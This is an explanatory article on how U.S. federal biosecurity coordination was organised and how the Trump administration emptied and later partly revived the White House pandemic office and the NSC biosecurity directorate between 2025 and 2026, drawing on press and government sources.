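# The Trump administration's cuts to federal biosecurity teams before August 2026

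## How the federal government organized biosecurity before January 2025

Biosecurity is the work of stopping people from misusing or releasing pathogens, toxins, or the knowledge and materials for making them. Biodefense is broader and includes preparing for, detecting and responding to any biological threat, whether it comes from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. In the United States, many federal agencies share both jobs, and a small White House staff has tried to coordinate them on and off since the 1990s.

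After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration emptied or shrank the White House offices responsible for biosecurity and cut related units elsewhere in government. In August 2026, The Washington Post reported that the White House was trying to strengthen its biodefenses again because officials feared that artificial intelligence could make deadly pathogens easier to create. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the report as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.

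The Biden White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) defines biodefense to cover harm to people, animals, plants and the environment, from reducing risks beforehand to recovering afterwards. Its glossary has no entry for biosecurity, but the plan uses the word under prevention, for efforts to keep governments and other groups from getting biological material, equipment or expertise for harmful ends. Journalists use the word more loosely. The Post's reporters applied it to laboratory security, parts of public health and international diplomacy, so a count of "biosecurity" staff may well include people who worked mainly on pandemics.

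### Why no single agency is in charge

No federal agency has ever had sole responsibility for biosecurity, partly because a single biological threat can involve the work of several agencies. A virus can pass from cattle to farm workers to airline passengers, and in the first days of an outbreak nobody may know whether someone released it on purpose. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the FBI held the spores as criminal evidence while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to evaluate the same substance, according to The Washington Times (2018). A single biosecurity department would have to take veterinarians, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts away from agencies that need them for other work.

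The rest of the explanation is institutional fragmentation, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has criticized for years. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) lists problems that no single agency can solve, including assessing threats and pooling surveillance data. Chris Currie of GAO told the magazine Security Management that each department has its own appropriations, congressional overseers and outside constituencies, which makes it very hard to set priorities across them. When the first Trump administration surveyed federal biodefense work, it found duties spread over 15 agencies and no clear answer about who was in charge. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Strategy to Strengthen Health Security and Prepare for Biothreats* (2022) put the number at 20. The difference probably reflects how the agencies were counted more than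 growth in their number.

### The division of labor

The work forms a rough chain. Intelligence analysts judge who might use a biological weapon and how. Biosurveillance, the collection and analysis of data that give early warning, picks up unusual illness. Researchers then characterize the pathogen and develop medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, tests and equipment, while response agencies try to contain the outbreak. Rules for laboratories and for companies that sell made-to-order DNA are meant to make the whole sequence less likely to start. At the end of 2024 the main holders of each job were these:

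| Job | Main bodies |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and warning | The Director of National Intelligence, who owed the White House a yearly assessment of biological threats |
| Detection | The CDC for people and the Department of Agriculture for livestock and crops, with Homeland Security sharing the analysis and forecasting |
| Research and countermeasures | The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), chiefly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration |
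| Outbreak response | HHS and the CDC at home, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development abroad, the FBI for suspected attacks |
| Rules for laboratories and DNA sellers | The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, working with the agencies that fund research |
| White House coordination | The National Security Council's health security directorate and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which Congress created in 2022 |

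The White House's 2022 implementation plan named lead agencies for each biosecurity task, often several for the same one. Five were to lead on better screening of DNA orders: Agriculture, Commerce, HHS, the Environmental Protection Agency and OSTP. Responsibility for detection was also divided. GAO auditors had earlier counted seven departments and agencies with primary responsibility for biosurveillance and urged the government to choose a single leader, according to Defense Daily.

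Laboratory rules had different gaps. NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering apply at institutions that take NIH money for such research, so a wholly private laboratory can fall outside them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. There was still no common federal framework for all laboratory oversight in August 2024, when *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) listed one as an option for Congress to consider.

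### How the White House coordinates agencies it does not run

The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that coordinates security policy among agencies, and its staff work in subject teams called directorates. A directorate works mainly by holding meetings and has no laboratories, grant money or field officers.

Presidents organize these meetings into levels. Under the rules of Trump's first term, the White House's Policy Coordination Committees were the day-to-day forum. Their members were mostly assistant secretaries, and NSC staff chaired them. Above them was the Deputies Committee, which could decide matters that did not need to go to the cabinet, then the cabinet members themselves, and then the president. Biden kept the same levels and renamed the lowest one.

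Biden set out how the White House would oversee agencies' work on biological threats in an October 2022 memorandum, *Countering Biological Threats, Enhancing Pandemic Preparedness, and Achieving Global Health Security* (White House, 2022). The NSC's Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense was to convene the lead agencies at least once a quarter to report their progress and any obstacles. The directorate would then send the national security adviser a list of gaps with options for closing them, and the adviser would give the president a summary once a year. Senior White House advisers were also to chair an annual cabinet-level exercise based on a health emergency.

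Disputes between departments go to more senior officials. Suppose Agriculture and HHS disagree over which of them should pay to test farm workers for a cattle virus. The NSC official chairing the meeting cannot order either one to pay, but can write down exactly what they disagree about and put it before their deputy secretaries, which is often enough to get one side to settle.

NSC staff also had some influence through budgets. Biden told agencies to identify biodefense spending in their yearly requests and review it with NSC staff, while the Office of Management and Budget judged whether the total matched the strategy's goals. He left agencies their full legal authority and did not require them to share military plans, intelligence activities or specific criminal investigations.

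Former officials from both the Obama and Trump White Houses think such an office can matter. Tim Morrison, who ran biodefense at the NSC under Trump, argued in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020) that only the NSC has a staff to make sure the president sees every option and that agencies then carry out the decision. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, told Abigail Tracy, for *How Trump Gutted Obama's Pandemic-Preparedness Systems* (2020), that the White House inevitably has to coordinate in a crisis because someone must break through bureaucratic obstacles quickly. Their views should be discounted somewhat because they are describing their own former jobs. But the mechanism they describe is plausible, since the staff can use their access to powerful people even though they have little power of their own.

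### Closed three times, restored three times

That access depends on the president's interest. Congress funds the NSC but otherwise has little oversight of it, the Congressional Research Service (2017) noted, and presidents can rearrange its staff as they like. Kenneth Bernard, who handled health security at the NSC under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, described what happened to his office in PBS NewsHour's *Why U.S. national security community has never prioritized public health until now*. The Bush administration abolished the office on arrival in 2001, then recreated it with five people after the anthrax attacks. The Obama administration abolished it again. Bernard blamed foreign policy officials, who tended to see the subject as a health issue and send it to HHS.

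The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed some 11,000 people, changed Obama's mind. *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the early American response as slow and chaotic. In 2016 the White House set up the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. Its first head, Beth Cameron, compared its job to that of a smoke alarm in her 2020 Washington Post essay, *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it*. Her staff followed outbreaks such as yellow fever in Angola and H7N9 influenza in China, and warned senior officials when one began to look unusual.

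In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's new national security adviser, eliminated the directorate in a wider reorganization. Its senior director, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, left and was not replaced. Whether Bolton had closed the directorate or merged it with others became a campaign issue when COVID-19 arrived. Cameron wrote that the White House had dissolved her old office. Morrison replied that it had combined three overlapping directorates, covering arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health, into one stronger directorate.

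Each account is partly right, because the office closed but most of its people and duties moved to another office. Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert* (2018) reported that Ziemer's remaining staff, many of them pandemic specialists, moved under Andrea Hall, the senior director for weapons of mass destruction. FactCheck.org's *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020) found that the administration had eliminated a key post but not the whole team or all of its functions.

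The harm done by the merger is harder to establish. Cameron told Tracy that a senior director gets only a couple of minutes in the national security adviser's regular meetings, and that one who also covers North Korea will use them for whatever is most pressing that day. That seems right about how attention works in a busy office, but it doesn't show that a separate directorate would have changed the course of COVID-19. Cameron herself wrote that nobody could assess the decision's full impact.

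Four months after the merger, in September 2018, Trump issued the first National Biodefense Strategy, which Congress had ordered in a 2016 defense law. It put natural, accidental and deliberate threats under one plan for the first time, with five goals and more than 240 activities. Trump made the health secretary chairman of a steering committee of eight agency heads, while the national security adviser kept the lead on policy. GAO auditors interviewed officials from the eight agencies and found that they were unsure how the committee would make decisions, especially about moving resources between agencies. Nobody had settled who would enforce those decisions. A cabinet secretary evidently struggles to direct other cabinet secretaries, but it is less certain whether the NSC would have done better, because the auditors were reviewing the arrangement's first year and could not interview the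 NSC's own experts.

Biden restored the directorate on his first day in office, January 20, 2021, through an executive order, *Organizing and Mobilizing the United States Government* (White House, 2021). His October 2022 strategy moved the lead from HHS to the White House. It kept the five goals and added a detailed plan that named agencies and set measurable targets, such as directly helping at least 50 countries strengthen their health security by 2025. Agencies were to report their progress to the directorate. This made the plan easier to follow but also more fragile, because tracking now depended on one small office that any president could close.

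Former officials told the Post that as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026), a reply to the Post's report, warned against treating a new administration's reorganization as proof of weaker preparedness. That warning is reasonable after the 2018 reorganization, but it matters more whether a senior official still has biosecurity as a main job and whether the specialists stay. The Atlantic Council itself criticized the second Trump administration's staffing.

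### Timeline, January 2025 to August 2026

The Post's report describes most of these events but does not date the closure of the NSC's health security unit or the break-up of biological threat units in the intelligence and homeland security agencies.

- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds the 2021 order that restored the NSC directorate, within hours of taking office, according to Wikipedia's *Executive Order 13987*.
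- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI, which called for stronger biological safeguards.
- January 2025: In a new memorandum the White House (2025) overrides earlier presidential guidance on the NSC's organization.
- July 2025: OPPR sits dormant and has had no director since the inauguration, by the account in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office*.
- July 2025: Gerald Parker, the NSC's senior biosecurity official, leaves the White House.
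- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which includes measures on biological risk.
- August 2025: The deadline for a revised policy on screening DNA orders passes without one.
- September 2025: Trump tells the United Nations that he wants to prevent biological weapons disasters.
- Spring 2026: The White House revives OPPR as Ebola spreads in Africa.
- Spring 2026: New AI models prove able to hack computer networks, and officials begin to favor government oversight of unreleased models.
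- Summer 2026: The administration releases a new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities.
- August 2026: Politico reports a new White House initiative on biological risks involving its cybersecurity office and a top HHS official.
- August 17, 2026: The Post's report on the rebuilding effort appears.

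## The White House pandemic office: its work, its emptying and its return

Presidents had opened and closed the NSC's health security office as they pleased. Congress created OPPR, the pandemic office, through the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022, so Trump could not abolish it alone, but he could leave it empty. By the end of June 2025 the office had no staff, and it stayed that way for about a year, until the White House, facing an Ebola epidemic, borrowed one official from the health department to run it.

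### What the law requires

Congress placed the office in the Executive Office of the President, under a director whom the president appoints, according to the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. The appointment does not need Senate approval. The director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics and other biological threats, and sits on the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council, the White House body for domestic affairs.

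The office has many duties for its size. The director must coordinate agencies' preparation and response, lead on the National Biodefense Strategy, and co-chair the interagency group on medical countermeasures with the health secretary. The director must also lead regular meetings of a working group that includes HHS, Homeland Security, Defense and the budget office. When the government responds to a biological threat that may endanger national security, the director has ten days to appoint someone to deal with affected industries. Congress also asked for a report on threats and gaps within 18 months of the law's passage and every two years after that. The second report was therefore due at the end of June 2026, when the office had been empty for a year.

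The director's powers are mostly to advise and convene. Congress authorized agencies to give the director information but did not require them to. The director may hire up to 25 employees, but the law sets no minimum. The director may also pay consultants and take officials on detail (temporary loan) from other agencies if the heads of those agencies agree.

The president could legally leave the office with a director and no other employees, since the law permits hiring staff but does not require it. Leaving the director's post vacant is much harder to defend. The law says the office "shall be headed by" a director, which is a requirement, and Congress assigned nearly every duty to the director personally, so a vacancy leaves nobody to carry them out. Writing in Think Global Health in 2025, a former OPPR leader called maintaining the office a legal obligation, and that seems right.

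The obligation is weak, though, because Congress set no deadline for filling the post and no penalty for leaving it vacant. The Biden administration took about seven months to open the office, a delay that is easy to excuse as setup time. Trump left the post vacant for more than 17 months, which looks more like a decision not to carry out the law. The law doesn't define when a delay becomes a refusal, so enforcement falls mostly to congressional committees. Congress did not remove the obligation in the meantime. The section still appears in a version of the U.S. Code that includes laws from the Congress that took office in January 2025.

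### What the office did

The Biden White House opened OPPR in July 2023 and gave it the duties of the White House COVID-19 and mpox teams, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*. Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general who had worked on the NSC's biosecurity team, became OPPR's first director on August 7. In an announcement quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, the White House described the office as permanent.

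Its best-documented work was on bird flu, which spread through American dairy herds in 2024. The response needed coordination because the cattle, the farm workers and the milk each came under a different agency. TIME reported that spring that OPPR was coordinating with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make sure milk was safe and working with farmers to contain the virus. Brenda Goodman of CNN wrote in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* that OPPR ran the federal response until January 20, 2025, and held regular meetings at which agencies shared their plans. Friedrichs told her that the office had worked "very much behind the scenes."

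The fullest account of OPPR's other work, in Think Global Health, was written by someone who led the office with Friedrichs. According to that account, OPPR led the domestic responses to clade I mpox, the more severe form of the disease, and to Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. It helped expand and refill the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency drugs and supplies, and sped up the development and purchase of tests and countermeasures for mpox, bird flu and respiratory syncytial virus. It also set up the Bio-5 Alliance, a partnership with allied countries and industry to protect vulnerable supplies of critical drugs.

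The same author describes a government-wide map of spending on medical countermeasures, which showed what the country had and what it lacked, and credits it with shifting federal research priorities toward bird flu. The map is probably the hardest item on the list for another agency to replace, because a department has little reason or authority to audit other departments' research budgets.

These claims also call for some caution, because the author was defending their own work soon after the last of the staff had left, and the agencies that ran the laboratories and signed the contracts must share the credit for some of the achievements. Reporting supports the claims about the bird flu work, although Goodman's account relies partly on Friedrichs. The claim that the map laid the foundation for faster responses in future is a prediction that nobody had tested before the office emptied.

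### The outbreak playbook

A large part of the office's job under Biden was to write a playbook for responding to outbreaks, according to *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, published in July 2026 by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Biden's team left behind hundreds of pages of plans, according to STAT's *As Ebola outbreak grows, Trump administration veers from previous government playbook*. The plans covered dozens of specific issues, including Ebola and how to bring Americans home from outbreak zones for treatment.

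The new administration knew about the playbook. In the week before the inauguration, Friedrichs took a copy to a tabletop exercise held for Trump's incoming cabinet to talk through an imagined crisis. Every member came except Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the future health secretary, Friedrichs told NOTUS in September 2025.

As OPPR wound down in 2025, the playbook went to the NSC, but it is less clear how much the government used it after that. Six people told STAT that the administration began disregarding the plans within weeks of taking office. Two of them were former CDC officials who had worked under Trump, which makes the charge harder to dismiss as partisan. In July 2026, with Ebola spreading, a former official told NOTUS that the White House had probably taken the playbook out again, but did not know how closely anyone was following it. Both accounts can be true. American Oversight (2026),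 a watchdog group, filed requests on July 16 for records showing which plans were guiding the government. The playbook survived, but a plan of several hundred pages is much easier to use when some of the people who wrote it are still there to say which parts apply.

### From about 20 people to none

Reports of the office's peak size differ. NOTUS put it at 15 employees in 2024, Goodman at about 20 people and Think Global Health at more than 20 experts. All three may be right, because the law distinguishes employees from consultants and officials on detail, so an office with 15 people on its own payroll could have more than 20 working there. None of the sources gives a breakdown, so this is only the most likely explanation.

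The later counts fit together better:

| Date | Reported state of the office | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Six staff at the handover | Think Global Health |
| Mid-March 2025 | One staff member | Goodman |
| End of June 2025 | No staff | Think Global Health |
| June 9, 2026 | Director's post vacant | KFF |
| July 27, 2026 | One official, on detail from HHS | NOTUS |

The largest drop in staff, from 15 or more people to six, had therefore happened by the time Trump's team took over. Some of it was probably ordinary turnover, since political appointees usually leave with the president who chose them and officials on loan from other agencies return when their assignments end. Unusually, the new administration did not replace the people who left.

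Within days of the inauguration, people outside government were treating the office as closed. In the Los Angeles Times (2025) on January 23, a retired Department of Agriculture scientist cited its "shuttering" as a sign that the new administration cared less about preparedness. The word was premature because a few staff remained, but the office was emptying. NBC New York reported that nearly a month into his term, Trump had still not named anyone to lead it.

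Trump's January 20 order on the organization of the NSC gave OPPR's director a seat on the council, according to CMM's *Pandemic Planning Downsized, Deadlier Bird Flu Strain Detected Again in U.S.* (2025). No director took the seat in 2025. Several outlets reported in February that Gerald Parker had the job, and NOTUS still described him as the office's appointed head in 2026. But the former OPPR leader writing in Think Global Health says Parker's post was at the NSC. By mid-March the White House had taken OPPR's pages off its website, and a source told Goodman it was unclear who the one remaining staff member reported to.

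Accounts differ on whether the last six staff members left or were pushed out by the White House. The Post reported, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the White House "removed all the staff." NOTUS wrote in September 2025 that the administration had fired most of them, then wrote in July 2026 that Biden's staff had left. The Think Global Health author wrote only that all six "had departed." That wording deserves some weight, because the author knew the office from the inside, was accusing the administration of dismantling it, and had good reason to write "fired" if it was true of the whole group.

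None of these accounts names the six or explains how each of them left. Some may have been on loan from other agencies that did not renew their assignments, which can empty an office without any dismissals. If the figure of six is right, "removed all the staff" refers to far fewer people than the 20 or more a reader might imagine. The administration is still responsible for the result, because it left the jobs open for a year when it could have filled them at any time.

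### Why Trump wanted it gone

In a TIME interview in spring 2024, months before the election, Trump said he would disband the office, which he called "a way of giving out pork." He said it sounded good politically but was very expensive and would not work, and that the government should instead move quickly once it saw a virus spreading.

The complaint about money is weak. Congress gave OPPR no grant program, and its director can sign contracts for studies only at the president's request. The office was also tiny by federal standards, with at most 25 employees.

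His point about speed is more serious. In 2026, with nobody working at OPPR, the government sent money and staff to fight Ebola within days, about as fast as in the two largest earlier epidemics, according to *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. So the office does not seem necessary for a quick start. But a quick start depends on stockpiles, plans and trained people that someone has to arrange in quieter years, and most of OPPR's duties under the law concern those years. KFF also warned that the lack of a clear coordinating body could hurt the response if the epidemic dragged on.

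The White House later gave a different reason for managing without a full office. In July 2026 a spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together, in partnership with the agencies. OPPR's duties had always overlapped with the NSC's, because Congress gave OPPR a leading role in the same biodefense strategy that the NSC's directorate was already tracking. A president could reasonably decide that one of the two offices was enough. But this is a weak defense of what happened in 2025, because the NSC's biosecurity directorate was also empty by July of that year, according to Think Global Health.

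### One official in July 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed its first cases of a new Ebola epidemic on May 15, 2026. KFF counted 3,200 reported cases and 1,405 deaths by July 25, and no vaccine was available for the species of virus involved. At the start of the epidemic, no NSC official had the specific job of coordinating the American response. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a House committee on June 2 that the administration was considering naming a single official to that role, according to the Miami Herald's *Rubio says US is considering naming official to run Ebola response* (2026).

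A month later the White House put Sara Brenner in charge of OPPR. A spokesperson told NOTUS that she was on detail from HHS to help with "the multiple ongoing outbreaks." At about the same time, Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, returned to the NSC as its director for bioresponse.

The evidence best fits a revival of the office at the start of July. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a list that its researchers update from public information, still showed the director's post as vacant on June 9. NOTUS dated Brenner's appointment to early July, and American Oversight linked to a July 1 Bloomberg report on it. An unannounced appointment in the second half of June is possible. The Post wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the office "was resurrected as Ebola spread in Africa this spring," which many readers would take to mean that it came back in the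 spring. If the office returned in July, "this spring" describes when Ebola was spreading.

Brenner is a physician in preventive medicine and public health who joined the FDA in 2019. She had advised the White House science office and worked on data and testing in the COVID-19 response under both Trump and Biden, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Two former health officials told NOTUS that she and Idowu were well placed to strengthen the administration's pandemic policy.

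Brenner's views on vaccines worried others. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* recounted that she has said she declined a COVID-19 vaccine while pregnant, and that she wrote in a memo that there was no evidence these vaccines benefit children. ("MAHA" is Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement.) Her views are relevant to the job because OPPR's director helps lead federal work on vaccines against biological threats.

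Brenner's position also raises a problem of independence. In an interview that the National Association of Federal Veterinarians reposted, a supporter of the office argued that it should give the president "an unvarnished assessment" of threats and choices. Brenner had been a senior counselor to Kennedy before the move, and she was still on loan from his department. An official in that position may find it hard to tell the president that HHS is getting something wrong. Her legal status was also unclear. The law's clause on the office's staff allows for employees on loan from other agencies, but the president must appoint the director, and the spokesperson described Brenner only as on detail to lead the office. KFF listed her as director by November 10, 2026.

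Most of the criticism was about the office's small staff. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run such an office "as an army of one," a quote The New Republic repeated. SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) put the staff at two, probably by including Idowu, who worked for the NSC. Bryon Cohen, a former OPPR adviser, called both women very experienced and capable, and said they deserved a full staff because they "only have so much time in the day."

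These critics are right about most of what the law requires of OPPR, although they were former officials, most of them anonymous, and people who have worked in an office tend to think it needs more staff. One well-connected person can coordinate the response to a single epidemic, and Obama set a precedent by appointing an Ebola coordinator in October 2014. But that person cannot also supervise countermeasure research, run a standing interagency group, review exercises and write reports for Congress. The revived office keeps its old name but looks more like the Ebola coordinator's job than the institution that existed in 2024.

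The office may not last even in that form. On November 30, 2026, Kennedy announced that Brenner "will soon take over" as acting head of the FDA, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). Neither CIDRAP nor ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) named a successor at OPPR. Brenner could in principle keep both titles, but running the FDA is more than a full-time job. If the office's staff has not grown since July, her move would leave it empty again.

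## The National Security Council's biosecurity staff

The White House said the NSC was sharing OPPR's work in 2026, but the NSC had lost most of its own biosecurity specialists. By the end of July 2025, its biosecurity directorate had no leader and one part-time employee.

### What the directorate did under Biden

The directorate had a wider job than OPPR. Biden's January 2021 order restoring it made its senior director responsible for monitoring biological threats, "whether naturally occurring, deliberate, or accidental," so the work covered terrorist attacks and laboratory leaks as well as new strains of influenza. The directorate also tracked agencies' progress on the National Biodefense Strategy, including their efforts to secure laboratories and keep dangerous material away from hostile groups.

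The White House's *U.S. Government Global Health Security Strategy* (2024) divided work between the two offices mainly by geography. OPPR led preparation and response inside the United States, while NSC staff coordinated policy on health threats abroad, including during outbreaks. A US Coordinator for Global Health Security, based in the directorate, chaired a council of senior officials from the agencies involved. The council heard disputes between agencies and received progress reports twice a year from embassy teams helping other countries improve their defenses. Stephanie Psaki was the first coordinator and the directorate's deputy head, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Agencies Must Collaborate to Tackle One Health Challenges*.

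The two offices' duties overlapped in practice, since diseases cross borders. When OPPR opened in 2023, HSToday described Paul Friedrichs as both its leader and the NSC's senior director. Former officials told NOTUS that OPPR had helped finish policies on biological threats, and one described the NSC and OSTP as the places where people worked on rules for risky research. Scientists, funding agencies and security officials worried about misuse must agree on such rules, which can stall for months if nobody keeps bringing these groups together.

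Raj Panjabi was senior director in 2023. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls learning that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief Biden at once. If a pandemic was beginning, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

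Panjabi advised waiting. His team had agreed in advance to treat sustained person-to-person spread as the sign of a real emergency. They worked with health officials to get data from emergency rooms near the village, compared the numbers with earlier years and found no unexpected rise. Panjabi is describing a call he got right, so we can't tell from his story how often the directorate was right. But it makes clear why the job needs specialists, because they must know beforehand which evidence would change their advice and whom to ask for it quickly.

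### Gerald Parker's six months

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2021 Biden order that gave the directorate its formal basis. He did so in *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that also directed the national security adviser to create any directorates the adviser thought necessary to "safeguard public health and fortify biosecurity." Trump also told OPPR's director to replace the 2024 global health strategy "as soon as practicable," although the post was vacant.

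Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, defends the administration's record in *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, where he lists the order among the signs that Trump's team takes biological risks seriously. The order is weak evidence of that, because Trump left the number and size of the directorates to the national security adviser, who could have assigned just one person to biosecurity and still complied.

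The choice of Gerald Parker was a better sign. Two officials said in early February 2025 that Trump had picked him to run OPPR, according to CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office*. CIDRAP's *Trump names One Health expert to lead pandemic response office* reported that Parker is a veterinarian who spent 26 years in the Army and also worked at the health, defense and homeland security departments. Under Biden, he chaired the board that advises the government on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) lists him and Panjabi as ex officio members.

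Ashish Jha, Biden's COVID-19 coordinator, told CBS that Parker was "a very good choice." The news brought "palpable relief" among infectious disease experts, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*. But one serving health official already worried that Parker would not have enough staff.

The February reports misstated Parker's job. He became the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, with a small team left over from the Biden administration, according to Think Global Health. The White House never corrected the earlier reports, Katherine Eban wrote in a July 2025 STAT story, which hogvet51's newsletter post *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness* quotes at length. As OPPR lost staff, Parker took over some of its work and supervised one staff member, possibly OPPR's last employee.

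Parker was trying to build a team while the White House was cutting staff across the NSC. In *The Purge*, Julia Curlee (2026), acting senior director for intelligence programs until the White House removed her in April 2025, describes three rounds of removals. On January 22, 2025, the White House told 160 career officials on detail from other agencies to clear their desks. It dismissed more people in April, including several senior directors whom Trump's team had appointed. On May 1 it removed Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, along with his deputy and dozens of career staff hired since the inauguration.

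The NSC had 186 policy staff at the end of Biden's term and fewer than 50 by June 2025. Congress had capped the number at 200 but set no minimum. The cuts went beyond biosecurity. The Western Hemisphere directorate had only its senior director left, and nobody on the staff covered Africa, where most Ebola outbreaks begin. The cuts look more like indifference to the NSC's specialist work in general than hostility to biosecurity.

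The cuts also disrupted the directorates' meetings. According to Curlee, the new senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart meetings between agencies, but the White House chief of staff suspended those meetings. They could resume only with the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, and regular meetings of assistant secretaries never resumed. Curlee lost her job in the purge and wants the old system back, so her broader judgments deserve somewhat less weight, but her account fits what Eban's sources said about Parker.

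Those sources told Eban that the White House had blocked Parker's attempts to hire for months. By the end he had no administrative staff and could not bring in more officials. He resigned in late July, after about six months. The blocked hiring is the obvious explanation for his resignation, although that account comes from anonymous officials and not from Parker.

Accounts differ slightly on how many staff remained after he left. Eban reported one part-time employee in the directorate, while Think Global Health called it empty. Three former NSC officials, Beth Cameron, Jon Finer and Psaki, wrote in *The Atlantic* (excerpted in KFF Health News' *Viewpoints*) that nobody remained in the White House "whose sole job" was to protect the country from biological threats. The three accounts are nearly compatible, since a part-time employee may well have had other duties.

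Accounts differ on how the rest of the team left. The former NSC officials wrote that Parker's staff were "pushed out," and NOTUS reported that the administration had fired most of them. Think Global Health wrote only that they left gradually. As at OPPR, some may have left because their details expired. Parker could not replace the people who left.

### The White House's reply

The White House called the claim that it had lost biosecurity expertise "fake news." A spokesperson said that thousands of administration employees worked on biosecurity risks (Wilkerson, 2025, *Tumult at FDA and the White House pandemic-preparedness office*). That is surely true if the figure includes the CDC, the Department of Agriculture and the military laboratories, but the critics were talking about the White House staff who coordinate those employees.

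The spokesperson also told STAT that the biosecurity portfolio had moved to the Homeland Security Council, the White House body for domestic security. Under Trump's January 2025 memorandum, a single staff served both councils, so the move could change who was in charge without adding staff. Several officials told Eban that the directorate was not functioning, regardless of its place on the organizational chart.

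Moving the biosecurity portfolio to the Homeland Security Council could have helped it, since Curlee describes the council under Miller as the administration's most effective policy body, and his office grew while the rest of the NSC shrank. But the subjects she lists are immigration, counterterrorism, cyber policy and the use of the military inside the country, not biosecurity. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in September 2025, a senior administration official declined to tell NOTUS who in the White House was working on the response. The official may have been guarding internal information, but the White House passed up an easy chance to show that someone was running the transferred portfolio.

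### The people who filled in

The White House did not leave the subject entirely alone after Parker's team dwindled. Three former officials told The Washington Post, in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that it had relied on "a small revolving cast of employees." They listed:

- a junior fellow without a security clearance
- a part-timer from the research organization Rand
- two CIA staffers with little expertise in the field
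- an Air Force doctor who had been a consultant to the White House medical office

The missing clearance is the most serious weakness on the list. Someone without a clearance cannot read classified intelligence about another country's weapons program or join meetings where officials discuss it, which rules out much of the work on deliberate attacks. The CIA staffers presumably had clearances but little background in biology or public health.

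Some of the other descriptions make the staff sound less qualified than they may have been. The NSC has always borrowed people from the CIA, and a part-timer from Rand might know the subject very well. Friedrichs was himself an Air Force doctor. Turnover was the larger problem. Curlee estimates that a new NSC official needs 12 to 18 months to learn the job, and less than 13 months passed between Parker's resignation and the Post's report. A former official told NOTUS that the administration had missed its deadlines for new research rules because of turnover at the NSC and OSTP.

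The Post's sources did not say when each person served or in which office, so the five people listed may not have worked as one team. "Revolving" suggests that some of them replaced others. The part-timer from Rand may be the part-time employee whom Eban found in July 2025, but neither report names the person.

In April 2026, CGSR (2026), a research center at the federal Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarized a biosecurity workshop and listed the White House's central coordinating role among the national capacities that had stood down. Two years earlier, according to the summary, national policy had had "a clear sense of direction and momentum." As a government laboratory, Livermore has no obvious reason to exaggerate this, but a workshop summary mostly records the attendees' impressions.

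### Rachel Idowu's return

The NSC regained a specialist in July 2026, when Rachel Idowu returned as director for bioresponse. She had been heavily involved in the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which was relevant experience as another large epidemic spread in Congo. One health official told NOTUS that she was "truly the right person to have in that office" and could do the work of two or three people.

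Her appointment filled only part of the gap. An NSC director normally works on one subject under a senior director, the rank that Panjabi and Parker held. Her title covers response, a narrower subject than Parker's portfolio of biosecurity and pandemics. KFF's list of officials (2026) showed the post of global health security coordinator as vacant on June 9. A later version, which showed Sara Brenner at OPPR, still listed the post as vacant.

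Ebola was taking up most of Idowu's time, so she could hardly have done much about laboratory security or deliberate attacks. A former health official told NOTUS that she and Brenner would have to be "very selective" about their priorities.

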